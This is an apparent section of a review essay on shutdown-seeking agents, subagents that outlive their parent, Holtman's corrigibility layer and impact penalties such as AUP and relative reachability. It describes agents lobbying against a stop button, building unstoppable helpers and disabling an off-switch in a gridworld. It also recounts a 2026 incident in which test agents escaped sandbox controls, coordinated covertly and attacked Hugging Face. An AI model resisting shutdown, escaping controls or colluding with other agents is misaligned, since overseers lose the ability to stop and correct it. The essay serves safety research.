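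A shutdown goal may even make a subagent less attractive to the parent. In a hypothetical case, a shutdown-seeking helper has a 5% chance of finding a way to switch itself off before the paperclips are ready. A helper with an ordinary goal has a 2% chance of failing before then. The parent gets its own shutdown with probability 0.95 if it builds the first helper and 0.98 if it builds the second, so it builds the second. That helper will keep running for years afterward, but this doesn't affect the parent's choice. The comparison with human designers fails because they have to live with what they build.

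Operators could refuse to shut down a shutdown-seeking agent until they had found a working switch on every helper it had built. The agent would then have a reason to install the switches, but also a reason to hide any helper that was hard to fit with one. An agent that wants to stay off permanently also has a reason to build helpers that won't restart it, but those helpers could keep running after it shuts down.

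### What counts as the agent itself

Gwern made a more general objection in the same discussion. Giving an AI the goal of shutting itself down gives it no goal about other AIs. If it creates another AI, its reward function does not depend on what that AI does.

This is right about the agent's final goal, but Goldstein and Robinson were arguing about the means to it. Their claim could still be true when an obedient subagent happens to be the parent's best way to get shut down, though nothing in the goal makes such cases common.

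Gwern also doubted that "itself" has a settled meaning for software. His example was AutoGPT, a 2023 program that works toward a goal by calling a language model repeatedly and can run many calls at once. "Itself" could mean a forward pass, a single run of the model that produces its next piece of text, but each forward pass ends on its own before anything acts on its output. It is unclear whether the agent is off when AutoGPT's own code is running but no forward pass is. It is also unclear whether shutting itself off requires the agent to erase every copy of the model, including copies on other people's machines.

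Modified models raise the same difficulty. Developers can compress a model, average it with another, or fine-tune it (train it further on new data). An agent doing programming work might write a variant of its own source code and train a new model from it. Gwern asked whether each of these would still be the same agent, and whether a new model that was the same agent would keep the shutdown goal.

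He added that selection would favor models without the shutdown goal. If 99 of 100 variants shut themselves down when they get the chance, only the remaining one is still running and available to copy. Users might also remove the goal deliberately, because an assistant that keeps trying to switch itself off is annoying. The argument depends on variants differing in whether they have the goal and passing that difference on, and on nobody checking new models before using them.

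Goldstein replied that, for agents that keep a "memory stream", a running record of their experiences in English, shutdown could mean adding nothing more to that record. He also expected an agent with at least human-level general intelligence to have some idea of what counted as itself, which designers could use to define shutdown.

Gwern answered that an agent can act without adding to its memory stream. It could work from a fixed record, or from the text already in the model's input, and write a script that looks for vulnerable computers and uploads a copy to them. It might also stop the official record from growing by making the file on disk read-only, and keep an identical record in the computer's working memory. The memory stream therefore cannot define shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson's other suggestion, a threshold on computation, works better because acting requires computation, but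 designers still have to decide whose computation counts.

Gwern answered the second reply with a dilemma about what counts as part of the agent. Under strict mathematical identity, two models that compute different functions are different things, so the original's shutdown goal would not cover a slightly altered copy. The agent could instead be defined to include anything that would be bad for people if left running. But an AI that could apply that definition accurately would already understand what is bad for people, and designers who could build such an AI would have little need for a shutdown goal.

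The dilemma leaves out definitions based on ancestry. A designer could require the agent to stop every program it started, every program those programs started, and so on. On a single machine, an operating system can record much of this ancestry without any theory of identity or human welfare. On Linux, for instance, ending a program does not by default end the programs it launched, but engineers know how to group programs and stop them together. Stopping every descendant becomes much harder once the agent has uploaded a script to somebody else's server or persuaded a person to run one. Gwern's argument therefore shows that designers can't let the agent decide what "itself" means, but it doesn't establish that designers can't define a usable boundary.

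### Holtman's car factory

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) tried to solve the subagent problem within the 2015 framework. He designed a safety layer for utility maximizers and tested it in a simulated car factory. The agent running the factory gets 2 units of utility for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. People eventually press a button to end petrol production, and after that each petrol car reduces the agent's utility by 2. Without the safety layer, the agent uses part of its production capacity to lobby people to press the button later.

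In Holtman's model, a single action is a bundle of commands to every actuator (a device such as a robot arm) and every subagent that could possibly exist. Machines the agent hasn't built yet don't receive their commands. Building one changes what the agent's actions do, but the list of actions stays the same. The model makes no basic distinction between robot arms, subagents, people and the weather. Holtman therefore doesn't need to define "subagent" before proving things about an agent that builds them.

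His first correction uses the same two terms as utility indifference, but the agent calculates them when somebody presses the button. In the simulations, this ended the lobbying but also made the agent plan as if nobody would ever press the button. In one run, just before somebody pressed the button, the agent interrupted production to install an upgrade for petrol cars that it never used.

Holtman then let the agent build a second petrol line under a subagent. One kind of subagent stops when the main agent sends a signal, and the other keeps building cars whatever happens. The two kinds cost the same. With only the first correction, the agent was indifferent between them, which fits the 2015 result.

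He therefore added a large penalty that applies before the press. At each step, the agent considers how well it could do if its goals changed to the post-press ones at that moment. If its expected result is below a set minimum, the penalty is 10,000. With this penalty, the agent built only the stoppable subagent.

After the button press in the example, the main line earns 10 per step from electric cars, and a petrol line that is still running costs 20. With an unstoppable line, the agent would lose 10 at every step, for a total of −100 if the factory never closed and the agent valued each later step 10% less than the one before, as in Holtman's simulations. With the stoppable line, the agent would lose 10 while the signal takes effect and then earn 10 per step, for a total of 80 on the same assumptions. Holtman set the minimum at 5, so only the unstoppable line incurs the penalty.

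### What Holtman proves and what he assumes

Holtman claims that his agent meets all five of the 2015 desiderata and a sixth of his own, that the agent should maintain the equipment it will need for shutdown. His proofs cover part of this. They show that the agent pursues its ordinary goal plus the penalty until somebody presses the button, and its post-press goal afterward. They depend on three assumptions:

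- The agent can always find a best action that leaves its reward function intact, and it takes that action.
- The reward calculations give the same result whichever version of the agent performs them.
- The rest of the world behaves the same way whichever of the reward functions is inside the agent.

Holtman also proves that if there is some chance the button will be pressed, the agent has an incentive not to replace itself with a successor whose goals after the press would lead to different behavior. This answers part of the 2015 objection. Soares and colleagues had placed the utility function outside the simulated world, where nothing could damage it, while Holtman put it inside, which gives the agent a reason to protect it.

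The agent may still give up this protection for a large enough reward. Holtman imagined a magical cat that offers the agent extra petrol cars if it removes the correction from its own reward function. The version with only the first correction refused four cars but accepted six, and its successor went back to lobbying. Adding a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function raised the number of cars needed to 5,006. The proofs don't rule this out because the cat breaks the first assumption.

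If the third assumption fails, the agent has an incentive to build a device that would sabotage electric-car production if it detected a reward function containing only the post-press goal. A press doesn't set the device off, because the agent keeps its full reward function and follows the post-press part of it. But the device lowers the value that the correction subtracts, so the agent gains by building it. Holtman calls this "virtual self-sabotage" and, in an appendix, gives an improved design that doesn't need the third assumption.

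The larger gap concerns subagents that work on parts of a job. Suppose the agent builds a line that makes only petrol engines, run by a subagent with no stop function. The goal Holtman gives the agent after the button is pressed counts finished cars, so the engine line incurs no penalty. None of the agents in his simulations would have a reason to make that subagent stoppable.

Holtman suggests that society could make components with built-in stop functions cheaper than those without. Designers could also penalize the agent for creating subagents that cannot be stopped, but they would have to define "created by the agent" and "stopped" with as few loopholes as possible. His example of a hobby club shows how difficult this is. The agent starts and subsidizes a club whose members build petrol engines for fun, and the engines go into its cars. After the stop button is pressed, the agent will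 probably end the subsidy, but it is unclear whether it may disband the club or must stop the members from founding another with their own money. If the rule considered only whether the agent had created the club, the agent would be responsible for shutting it down. Holtman proposes using something like property rights to limit the agent's responsibility to its own part of the world.

His main claim, however, relies on the expectation that a capable agent will usually build subagents it can control, because it can't be sure which subgoals it will have later. For example, a factory agent might want its engine line to stop when a warehouse fills up. This is plausible, and it gives the agent a practical reason to build stop functions that doesn't depend on the button. But it is an assumption about what will be useful, and the agent still doesn't take the button press into account when it plans.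 If an engine line will clearly be useful for years, the agent has little reason to spend resources on a stop function for it.

A subagent that obeys its parent may also keep going when the parent is off. In Holtman's simulation, the main agent stays on after the button is pressed and sends the stop signal itself. If the button had cut the main agent's power, the second line would have kept building petrol cars even though its subagent was the stoppable kind. Holtman concludes that an agent that quickly accepts new goals is more useful than one that fully shuts down. Operators could tell such an agent which subagents to stop and how. That would make cleanup easier, but the agent would have to keep running, whereas a shutdown-seeking agent would want to be off as soon as possible.

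### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 showed how hard it can be to tell how many agents need to be stopped. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models in internal cybersecurity tests got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. The models communicated through unauthorized channels and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

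Two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behavior. About 1,200 agents were involved between 7 and 13 July, each in a separate sandbox (Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and roughly 700 of them directly attacked Hugging Face (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). Before the investigation, people had believed that only one or two agents were responsible. Stopping two agents on that belief would have left nearly 700 attacking agents running.

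OpenAI had started these agents separately for its tests, so none was another's subagent. The incident therefore isn't evidence about whether an agent builds obedient helpers. It does show that agents can combine their work without any of them creating the others, so a rule that stops an agent and its descendants could leave its collaborators running. A comment under the forum version of *Brief independent investigation* also quotes the case of an agent that judged another agent's actions to be malicious and refused to take part, but the attack went ahead without it.

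OpenAI could have stopped the tests earlier. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the suspicious activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. Even an agent that accepted every stop order would have kept running, because nobody gave one.

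The agents reached Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. This did not require any agent to agree to shut down, but it protected only Hugging Face. The agents had also entered other companies' environments, including that of a Modal Labs customer. On 29 July, OpenAI (2026) said it was working with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to confirm what the models had done in its own network, at Hugging Face and elsewhere. According to OpenAI's technical report, the safeguards on its released products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. OpenAI plans to centralize its incident response and monitor agents' written reasoning more widely.

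Two members of the US Congress cited the breach when they introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act". According to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Shocked the World When Its AI Agents Hacked Another Company*, the bill would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down or slow their models. A company that cut off a model it hosted would stop every agent that depended on it, which a switch on a single agent could not do. It would not stop a script that one of those agents had already left running on someone else's computer.

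## How impact penalties work and how they have performed

While an agent is still working, impact regularization penalizes it for changes to the world that its task did not require, such as leaving a script running on someone else's computer. The designers don't have to list these changes beforehand.

The penalty has to be the right size. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares an agent that has to cross a room past a vase with an agent that has to make an omelette. Breaking the vase and breaking the eggs are both irreversible, so a rule against all irreversible actions would prevent the agent from making the omelette. Under a moderate penalty, the agent making the omelette still breaks the eggs, because it can't get its reward any other way. The agent crossing the room walks around the vase, because the detour takes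 only a little extra time.

Most proposals share one form. At each step the agent receives

task reward − λ × d(actual state, baseline state)

The baseline is the state of the world that the agent's effects are measured against, *d* is the distance from that baseline, and λ is the weight on the penalty. Designers have to choose all three, and *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) reviews what can go wrong with each choice.

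### What to compare the world with

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state, which works when only the agent changes the world. Krakovna and colleagues show how this baseline can fail when other things change too, using a gridworld, a small simulated world made of squares. The agent has to reach a goal square in a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt is carrying a dish toward a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the dish, the world can't return to its starting state, and the agent is penalized even though it didn't cause the change. The agent can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

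The inaction baseline compares the current world with the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten anyway, so the meal adds no penalty. But this baseline can lead an agent to undo its own work, which researchers call offsetting. In another gridworld, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Mickey's broom could likewise fill the cauldron, score its point and pour the water out. Yudkowsky's example is an agent that cures cancer and then keeps the death rate constant.

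*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a stepwise version, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase, when it earns the reward. After that, the intact vase is part of the baseline, and breaking it would be a new deviation.

A penalty that looks only one step ahead misses delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing at that step. So the agent has to compare two simulated futures, one in which it takes the action and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing from the start. This requires a good model of the world, and the comparison can be misleading. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent considering a jump would have to judge it by a simulation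 in which it makes no attempt to land.

Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If an agent driving along a winding road stops steering, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues note that under the stepwise baseline, such an agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because doing nothing would have crashed the car and spilled the coffee anyway. Following the road would be a better baseline, but then designers would need a different baseline for every task. Lindner and colleagues consider this an open problem that must be solved before impact penalties are used for tasks that need continuous control.

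Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) answer in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that a baseline only has to represent what happens by default. It needn't be safe, because its purpose is to keep the agent from being penalized for outcomes it didn't cause. That is a fair answer for the sushi, which the customer would eat whatever the agent did. It is less convincing for the car, because the default there is a crash that the agent's own inaction would cause.

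### How to measure the distance

An obvious measure of impact is how hard it would be to return from the actual state to the baseline. But this measure reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is no larger than for breaking one. An agent making an omelette would incur the maximum penalty by breaking the first egg, and no further penalty if it then set fire to the kitchen.

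Relative reachability counts how many other states the agent has put out of reach. Let R(x; y) be γⁿ if the agent needs *n* steps to get from state x to state y, where γ is a discount factor of at most 1, and let it be 0 if the agent can never get there. (With γ = 1, R is 1 for every state that the agent can reach.) The distance is the average loss over all states *s*:

d = (1 / number of states) × Σₛ max(R(baseline; s) − R(actual; s), 0)

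Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces states with goals. The designers pick *N* auxiliary goals, which need have nothing to do with the task. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most value that the agent could still get on goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*. The distance is the average change compared with doing nothing:

d = (1/N) × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

The 2019 version adds up the changes instead of averaging them, and divides by the total value attainable after doing nothing, so the units of the goals don't matter. Relative reachability is close to a special case of AUP, with one goal for each state and a penalty only for losses. AUP also penalizes gains, partly because an agent that avoids shutdown gains ability and becomes harder to correct.

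Turner and colleagues argue that random goals can protect what people care about because goals tend to be helped or hindered together. Spilling paint on a factory floor hinders every goal that requires a clean floor, and breaking a machine hinders every goal that requires the machine. Those goals probably include the one the designers should have specified, even if nobody has written it down.

### A vase in six squares

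In a simple example, an agent moves through a grid with two rows of three squares. It starts at the top left, earns 1 point for reaching the top right, and loses 0.05 points for each move. A vase stands on the top middle square and breaks if the agent walks onto it. The direct route takes two moves and the route along the bottom row takes four, so without an impact penalty the agent earns 0.9 points by breaking the vase and 0.8 by going around it.

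This world has 11 states because the agent can be on any of five squares while the vase is intact and any of six once it is broken. The agent can reach all 11 states until the vase breaks, and then only the six with a broken vase. With γ = 1 and the stepwise baseline, the relative reachability penalty is 5/11, or about 0.455, for the direct route and zero for the detour.

In this example, AUP uses two auxiliary goals, standing at the bottom left and standing there with the vase intact. A goal that is *n* moves away is worth 0.9ⁿ. Both goals start one move away, so each is worth 0.9 if the agent does nothing. Stepping onto the vase puts the first goal two moves away (0.81) and makes the second impossible (0), an average change of 0.495. The next move, to the top right, lowers the first goal's value to 0.729, which adds 0.0405 for a total of 0.5355. On the detour, the value of both goals rises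 from 0.9 to 1 and then falls to 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, so the changes add up to 0.371.

| | Through the vase | Around the vase |
|---|---|---|
| Reward minus cost of moves | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Relative reachability penalty | 0.455 | 0 |
| AUP penalty | 0.536 | 0.371 |

With relative reachability, the agent goes around the vase at any weight above 0.1/0.455, or about 0.22. AUP needs a weight of at least 0.61. AUP also penalizes ordinary walking, because walking brings some goals closer and takes others farther away. Above a weight of about 2.16, the penalty for the detour exceeds the reward, so the agent stays where it is. A discount factor closer to 1 reduces the penalty for walking. In Turner and colleagues' own gridworlds, low discount factors also made the penalty for movement high, and 0.996 worked best in the gridworld they examined most closely.

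### The gridworld experiments

In a later version of their paper, which covers AUP and the stepwise baseline, Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of three baselines and three distance measures. They used the sushi restaurant and the vase on the belt, and also a world in which a box blocks the way to the goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it gets permanently stuck. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes it to the side. The agent learned from 10,000 training runs. A score of 1 meant the desired behavior, and 0 meant the unsafe behavior.

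An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the restaurant, 0.98 with the vase and 0 with the box, so only the box world tested whether a penalty prevents harm. The other two tested whether a penalty causes harm, and some did. With the starting state as the baseline, agents using relative reachability or AUP scored 0 in the restaurant because they took the dish. With the inaction baseline, most versions of the penalty led the agent to put the vase back on the belt. Agents penalized for the difficulty of returning to the baseline scored 0 in the box world with every baseline, since pushing the box in either direction is irreversible. Relative reachability and AUP did well in all three worlds with the stepwise baseline.

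These scores probably overstate how well the penalties work. For each penalty, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on a safety measure hidden from the agent. Outside a test, designers who had such a measure could reward the agent for it instead of using a penalty.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, one of which had an off-switch. Their default settings were 30 random auxiliary goals and a weight of 0.67. In the four worlds without a switch, the agent could push a crate into a corner, bump into a pedestrian, put a rescued vase back on a belt, or block a pallet on its way to a worker. An ordinary agent trapped the crate and hit the pedestrian. An AUP agent with a perfect model of its world got the best result in all five worlds, and a version that learned without a model got the best result in all but the off-switch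 world.

They then changed one design choice at a time. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent blocked the pallet, and when it was plain inaction, the agent put the vase back, as in Krakovna and colleagues' experiments. In the crate world, five random goals were enough to protect the crate. This supports the claim that an action that makes one goal easier or harder to reach tends to do the same for others, at least in worlds with a few dozen states.

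Their 2020 successor to relative reachability uses a bonus instead of a penalty. Krakovna and colleagues argue that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterward. If it breaks the vase now, nobody can later ask it to put flowers in it. So the agent earns a bonus for the tasks it could still do. For a task that it could finish in *n* steps from the actual state and in *n*′ steps from the baseline, the bonus is proportional to

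γ^max(n, n′)

With γ = 0.9 and a baseline that is two steps from the goal, the agent can earn at most 0.81. If its actions have left it five steps away, it earns 0.59. If it is only one step away, it still earns 0.81, so it gains nothing by improving on the baseline. In the restaurant, the customer eats the dish in the baseline, so every future task involving that dish is worth zero whether or not the agent saves it.

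This let them define interference exactly. An agent has an incentive to interfere if, when its task gives no reward, some course of action would get it a larger bonus than the default one. They proved that their bonus creates no such incentive in a world without chance events, where it gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability.

They compared the future-task bonus with a bonus for being able to return to the starting state, which an agent loses as soon as its task requires it to do something irreversible. In a puzzle where the agent had to collect coins, which vanish when taken, the return bonus had no effect, and the agent pushed every box against a wall. An exact version of the future-task bonus prevented all side effects in the worlds it could handle, but it ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. An agent using a neural network's estimate of the bonus left an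 average of 1.04 boxes stuck in that puzzle and 0.53 in the two-box puzzle. It also broke the vase in about 12% of runs in the simplest world, where an agent using the exact version never broke it.

### SafeLife

All these worlds are tiny, and most contain one thing to avoid. Wainwright and Eckersley's *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) offered a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbors are alive. A small disturbance can spread and destroy a distant pattern. The first agents they trained in it performed their tasks well but tended to cause large side effects.

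*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks. Random goals over billions of states would take far too long to learn, so the researchers let the agent wander for 100,000 steps and trained a network to compress what it saw into a single number. The only auxiliary goal was to make that number high. The agent spent a million steps learning to do this, then usually 3.9 million more learning the task with the penalty. The side-effect score compared the green patterns at the end of a run with what they would have become without the agent. The agent received no task reward for leaving the patterns alone.

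| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build gray cells, few green patterns | 28% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about equal |
| Build gray cells, more green patterns | 63% | lower |
| Build gray cells among cells that appear at random | 39% | 111% |

Surprisingly, the penalty increased the reward. Turner and colleagues suspect that it happened to guide the agent's learning, and they don't claim that a perfect agent would earn more reward with it. They also can't explain why four or eight auxiliary goals did worse than one, the reverse of what they had seen in the small gridworlds. They measured these results on the levels the agent had trained on, but in a separate test with a new level for every run, the agent also caused fewer side effects with the penalty than without it.

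An agent with a much cruder penalty, which counted the cells that differed from their starting values, caused fewer side effects than an AUP agent in two of the three tasks without random cells. But it earned less reward, and usually none when cells appeared at random. AUP's advantage is therefore clearest in a world that keeps changing on its own, which is also where people would most need it.

### Effects that the agent should undo

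The stepwise baseline stops the agent from breaking the vase it has just rescued by removing any incentive to undo earlier effects. In the future-task paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that leaves a house to go shopping. If it leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the simulated future contains a broken vase. At the next step, the broken vase is already part of the baseline. Closing the door then does nothing to offset the penalty, so the agent leaves it open if closing it would cause a delay.

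They therefore recommend returning to the inaction baseline, which compares the open door with a house that the agent never left. To keep the agent from undoing its work, designers can reward it for every state in which the task remains done. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent unwanted offsetting may also make the agent ignore damage in those states. Many tasks, such as running a factory, are never finished. An agent that keeps collecting reward after finishing its task has a new reason to resist being switched off.

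Lindner and colleagues suggest separating the consequences of finishing the task from the agent's other effects. If designers have a diagram of what causes what, they can forbid the agent to interfere with anything that results from reaching the goal and let it undo the rest. An agent that cures cancer would not be allowed to cancel out the patients' survival, because that results from the cure. If an agent opens a door on its way to the shop, it can close the door again, since opening it was only a step toward the goal. This matches what people want in both cases. But someone has to supply the diagram, and Lindner and colleagues leave open how to extend the idea to tasks without a goal state.

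### Good effects and chaotic ones

Measuring how much has changed doesn't show whether the change is bad. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. In an invented case, one reaction releases a kilogram of poison for each batch and another releases five kilograms of oxygen. The agent chooses the poison because it brings a smaller penalty. Changing the penalty's weight doesn't help, because the agent still prefers the poison until the weight is so large that the plant closes. Because the penalty depends only on the size of the change, an agent that found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air would also be penalized for using it.

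Designers can choose auxiliary goals that reflect what people value, such as clean water downstream of the plant, so that the penalty applies to the poison. But they have to think of the water first, and impact penalties were attractive because designers wouldn't have to list such things. Lindner and colleagues also suggest having the agent ask its designers about a plan when the penalty is high. I find this more promising, since people can often tell poison from oxygen when they see a particular plan, even if they would have forgotten to mention the poison in advance.

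Chaotic systems cause a different difficulty. The weather is so sensitive that walking across a field may change which towns get rain a month later. An agent that could foresee this would find that every action leads to a world very different from the baseline. A large penalty weight would stop it from doing anything, but a weight small enough to let it walk may no longer deter it from causing a hurricane. The problem gets worse as the agent gets better at forecasting, because it can trace more of its effects.

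In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed two remedies, which Lindner and colleagues discuss. One is to describe the world coarsely, so that small differences disappear. But a change in the weather would show up even in a coarse description, and an advanced agent might adopt a finer one to improve its predictions. The other is to compare probabilities instead of particular futures. If the chance of rain in a town is 30% whether or not the agent crosses the field, the walk has no measurable effect, even though it may change which days are wet. Deliberately creating a hurricane would change the probabilities greatly. As of 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no working penalty based on comparing probabilities. AUP may already provide part of the benefit, because rain on Tuesday instead of Wednesday leaves most goals about as attainable as before.

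### Setting the weight

Turner and colleagues suggested in 2019 that designers start with a large weight and reduce it until the agent does something useful. An agent tuned this way should err on the side of doing too little. Lindner and colleagues reply that the range of good weights may be so narrow that a designer skips it while reducing the weight. In the world of six squares, a designer who started AUP's weight at 5 and divided it by ten would go straight from an agent that never moves to one that breaks the vase.

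The upper end of the workable range for the penalty weight, λ, can be easy to find. In the 2019 gridworlds, reaching the goal earned 1 point and ended the run, so the agent could no longer achieve any of its auxiliary goals. The penalty before scaling was therefore all the auxiliary value the agent could have attained after doing nothing, and dividing by that same value gave exactly 1. Reaching the goal was worth 1 − λ, so the agent never did it at any weight above 1. In SafeLife, where Turner and colleagues used a final weight of 0.1, the agent became more cautious at 0.5 and stopped moving altogether at higher weights.

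A recent experiment with language models adjusts the weight while the agent is running. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play text adventures from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, in which a player can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. A weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was called five times to score each available action for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The penalty was the sum of the absolute differences between these scores and those of a baseline action. It has the same form as AUP's penalty, but uses Haiku's scores in place of attainable values.

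After each action the weight changes by η × (ℓ − α), where ℓ is the number of avoidable violations, α is the rate the designers will accept and η is a step size. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.1, one violation raises the weight by 0.09 and each clean action lowers it by 0.01. Nine clean actions therefore cancel one violation, which keeps the long-run rate near one in ten. Overman and Bayati prove that the average rate can't stay above α, provided the baseline action is harmless and a large enough weight always makes the agent choose it.

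In ten runs of 100 steps of the game *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the model had a violation rate of 21.5% and an average reward of 54.0 with no penalty. With a target of 15%, the violation rate was 12.7% and the reward was 55.5. With a target of 5%, the violation rate fell to 6.2% and the reward to 39.5, not far above the 35.0 the model earned by always taking the baseline action.

This is good evidence that an automatic rule can find a workable weight, but much weaker evidence that anyone can measure impact. The game has no "do nothing" action, so the baseline was the action with the fewest ethical violations. The overseers scored actions on ethical questions that the designers had chosen. The method therefore already relied on a way of recognizing harm, whereas AUP was meant to work without one. The rule also learns from violations after they occur, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it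 is less suited to very rare catastrophes, where the first violation may itself be the catastrophe.

### What the penalty is for

Researchers had built and tested these penalties before they agreed on what problem the penalties were supposed to solve. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) propose defining the problem as how an assistant should act before it knows its true objective. A person tells the assistant the objective some time after it starts work, and from then on it pursues that objective as well as it can.

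They prove that it should balance two things, the reward it expects to earn before the correction and its ability afterward to achieve whatever the objective turns out to be. If the person has the same probability *p* of revealing the objective at every step, the assistant can do this by maximizing

average reward − (p / (1 − p)) × (attainable value at the baseline − attainable value now)

Both attainable values are averages over all the objectives that the person might reveal. This has the same form as an impact penalty, with a weight that depends on the chance of correction at each step. The weight is about 0.01 when that chance is 1%, and 1 when it is 50%. If nobody will ever correct the assistant, it has no reason to keep its options open.

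To test the idea, they had agents act for ten steps in two of the earlier gridworlds and then gave them one of 1,000 random objectives. In the crate world, AUP did better than an ordinary agent on 78% of the objectives. In the pedestrian world it did better on only 49%, and the authors say they are unsure why. When the true objective was to reach the goal without the side effect, AUP did much better in both worlds.

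The result supports AUP's general approach but doesn't justify its details. The formula above penalizes losses and rewards gains, whereas AUP penalizes both, and Turner and colleagues haven't derived AUP from their model. They add that someone could know the right trade-off without knowing how to train an AI to make it.

Their model does explain why side effects would matter to someone who, like Thornley, plans to stop an agent and correct it. Side effects limit what the corrected agent can still achieve. But in the model, harm matters only if it lowers expected reward or removes options. If the designers' uncertainty gives every state the same average reward, only the options count. An agent would then receive no penalty for injuring a pedestrian who had recovered by the time of the correction, as long as every possible objective was still as achievable as before.

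## Why impact penalties do not yet bound an agent that switches off

Designers who plan to stop an agent and correct it could add an impact penalty to its objective to reduce the damage it does before the stop. The penalty would have to work for an agent that will stop running, either because an operator switches it off or because it seeks shutdown. Researchers designed most penalties for agents that keep running, and shutdown changes what those penalties measure.

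### A flood that starts after the stop

Suppose Mickey's broom fills the cauldron through a pipe and sets the valve to open again ten minutes after its own shutdown. The floor is still dry when the broom shuts down, so a penalty that counts the water on the floor at each step until then is zero. A penalty applied after shutdown can't influence the broom. The objective therefore has to penalize the later flood when the broom sets the valve.

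As with the vase placed on a conveyor belt, this requires comparing simulated futures in which the agent takes no further action (inaction rollouts). The flood occurs only in the future where the broom has set the valve.

The charge depends on how far ahead the simulation looks. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single later time, which was step 9 in their gridworlds. With one step per minute, that comparison would miss a flood that began in minute 10, and also one that had drained away by minute 9. Krakovna and colleagues add up all the later steps, with less weight on distant ones. If V is the value of whatever the penalty tracks, they calculate this sum for each future and compare the results:

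(1 − γ) × Σₖ γᵏ × V(state after k steps of inaction)

With γ = 0.99 and one-minute steps, everything from the tenth minute onward gets about 90% (0.99¹⁰) of the total weight. If the broom set the valve to open after a day, the flood would get only about a two-millionth (0.99¹⁴⁴⁰). Raising γ to 0.9999 would increase the flood's share to 87%, but a flood delayed by a year would still get almost no weight. An agent penalized this way therefore has a reason to postpone damage as well as to prevent it.

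Rollouts also require a world model that continues past the agent's own shutdown. An agent that learns only from its own experience never sees what happens after it is switched off for good, so it can't check its predictions about that period. AIXI is an extreme case, since its model predicts no observations after death. Designers could train the agent on records of what happened after other agents stopped, but it would still have to predict how people respond. If the model predicts that Mickey will notice the water and close the valve, the simulated flood shrinks and the agent's penalty falls, even though Mickey is the one who stops the flood.

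A program that an agent leaves running after it shuts down is harder to predict than a simple device such as a valve. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that no general method can decide whether an agent modified by an attacker will ever violate its safety requirements, although a check over a limited period is possible. The proof uses the halting problem, which shows that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. An agent would face the same limit if it tried to predict everything an arbitrary program will do after the agent shuts down.

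Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating the agent's actual plan, so that the penalty for an action takes into account the steps planned after it. That would be a mistake for an agent that somebody may switch off at any moment. Suppose the broom opens the valve and intends to close it five minutes later. The simulated plan contains no flood, so opening the valve incurs no penalty. But if Mickey stops the broom after two minutes, the water keeps running. An inaction rollout penalizes opening the valve because it simulates the broom doing nothing afterwards.

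This penalty comes close to Yudkowsky's test for an abortable plan, because at each step it is based on what would follow if the agent stopped there. But it doesn't account for what an abort procedure would do. It would penalize a crane operator for every load that might fall if the controls went dead, even if an abort signal would lower the load safely. If designers had a fixed abort procedure that worked, they could instead simulate the agent carrying out that procedure and doing nothing else.

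### The Correction experiment

Inaction rollouts also affect whether an agent leaves its off-switch alone. Turner and colleagues tested this in a gridworld called Correction, where the agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal square. The run ends after two steps unless the agent disables the off-switch by touching it. The agent can't reach the goal in time without disabling the switch, so the best result is to let the shutdown happen and earn nothing.

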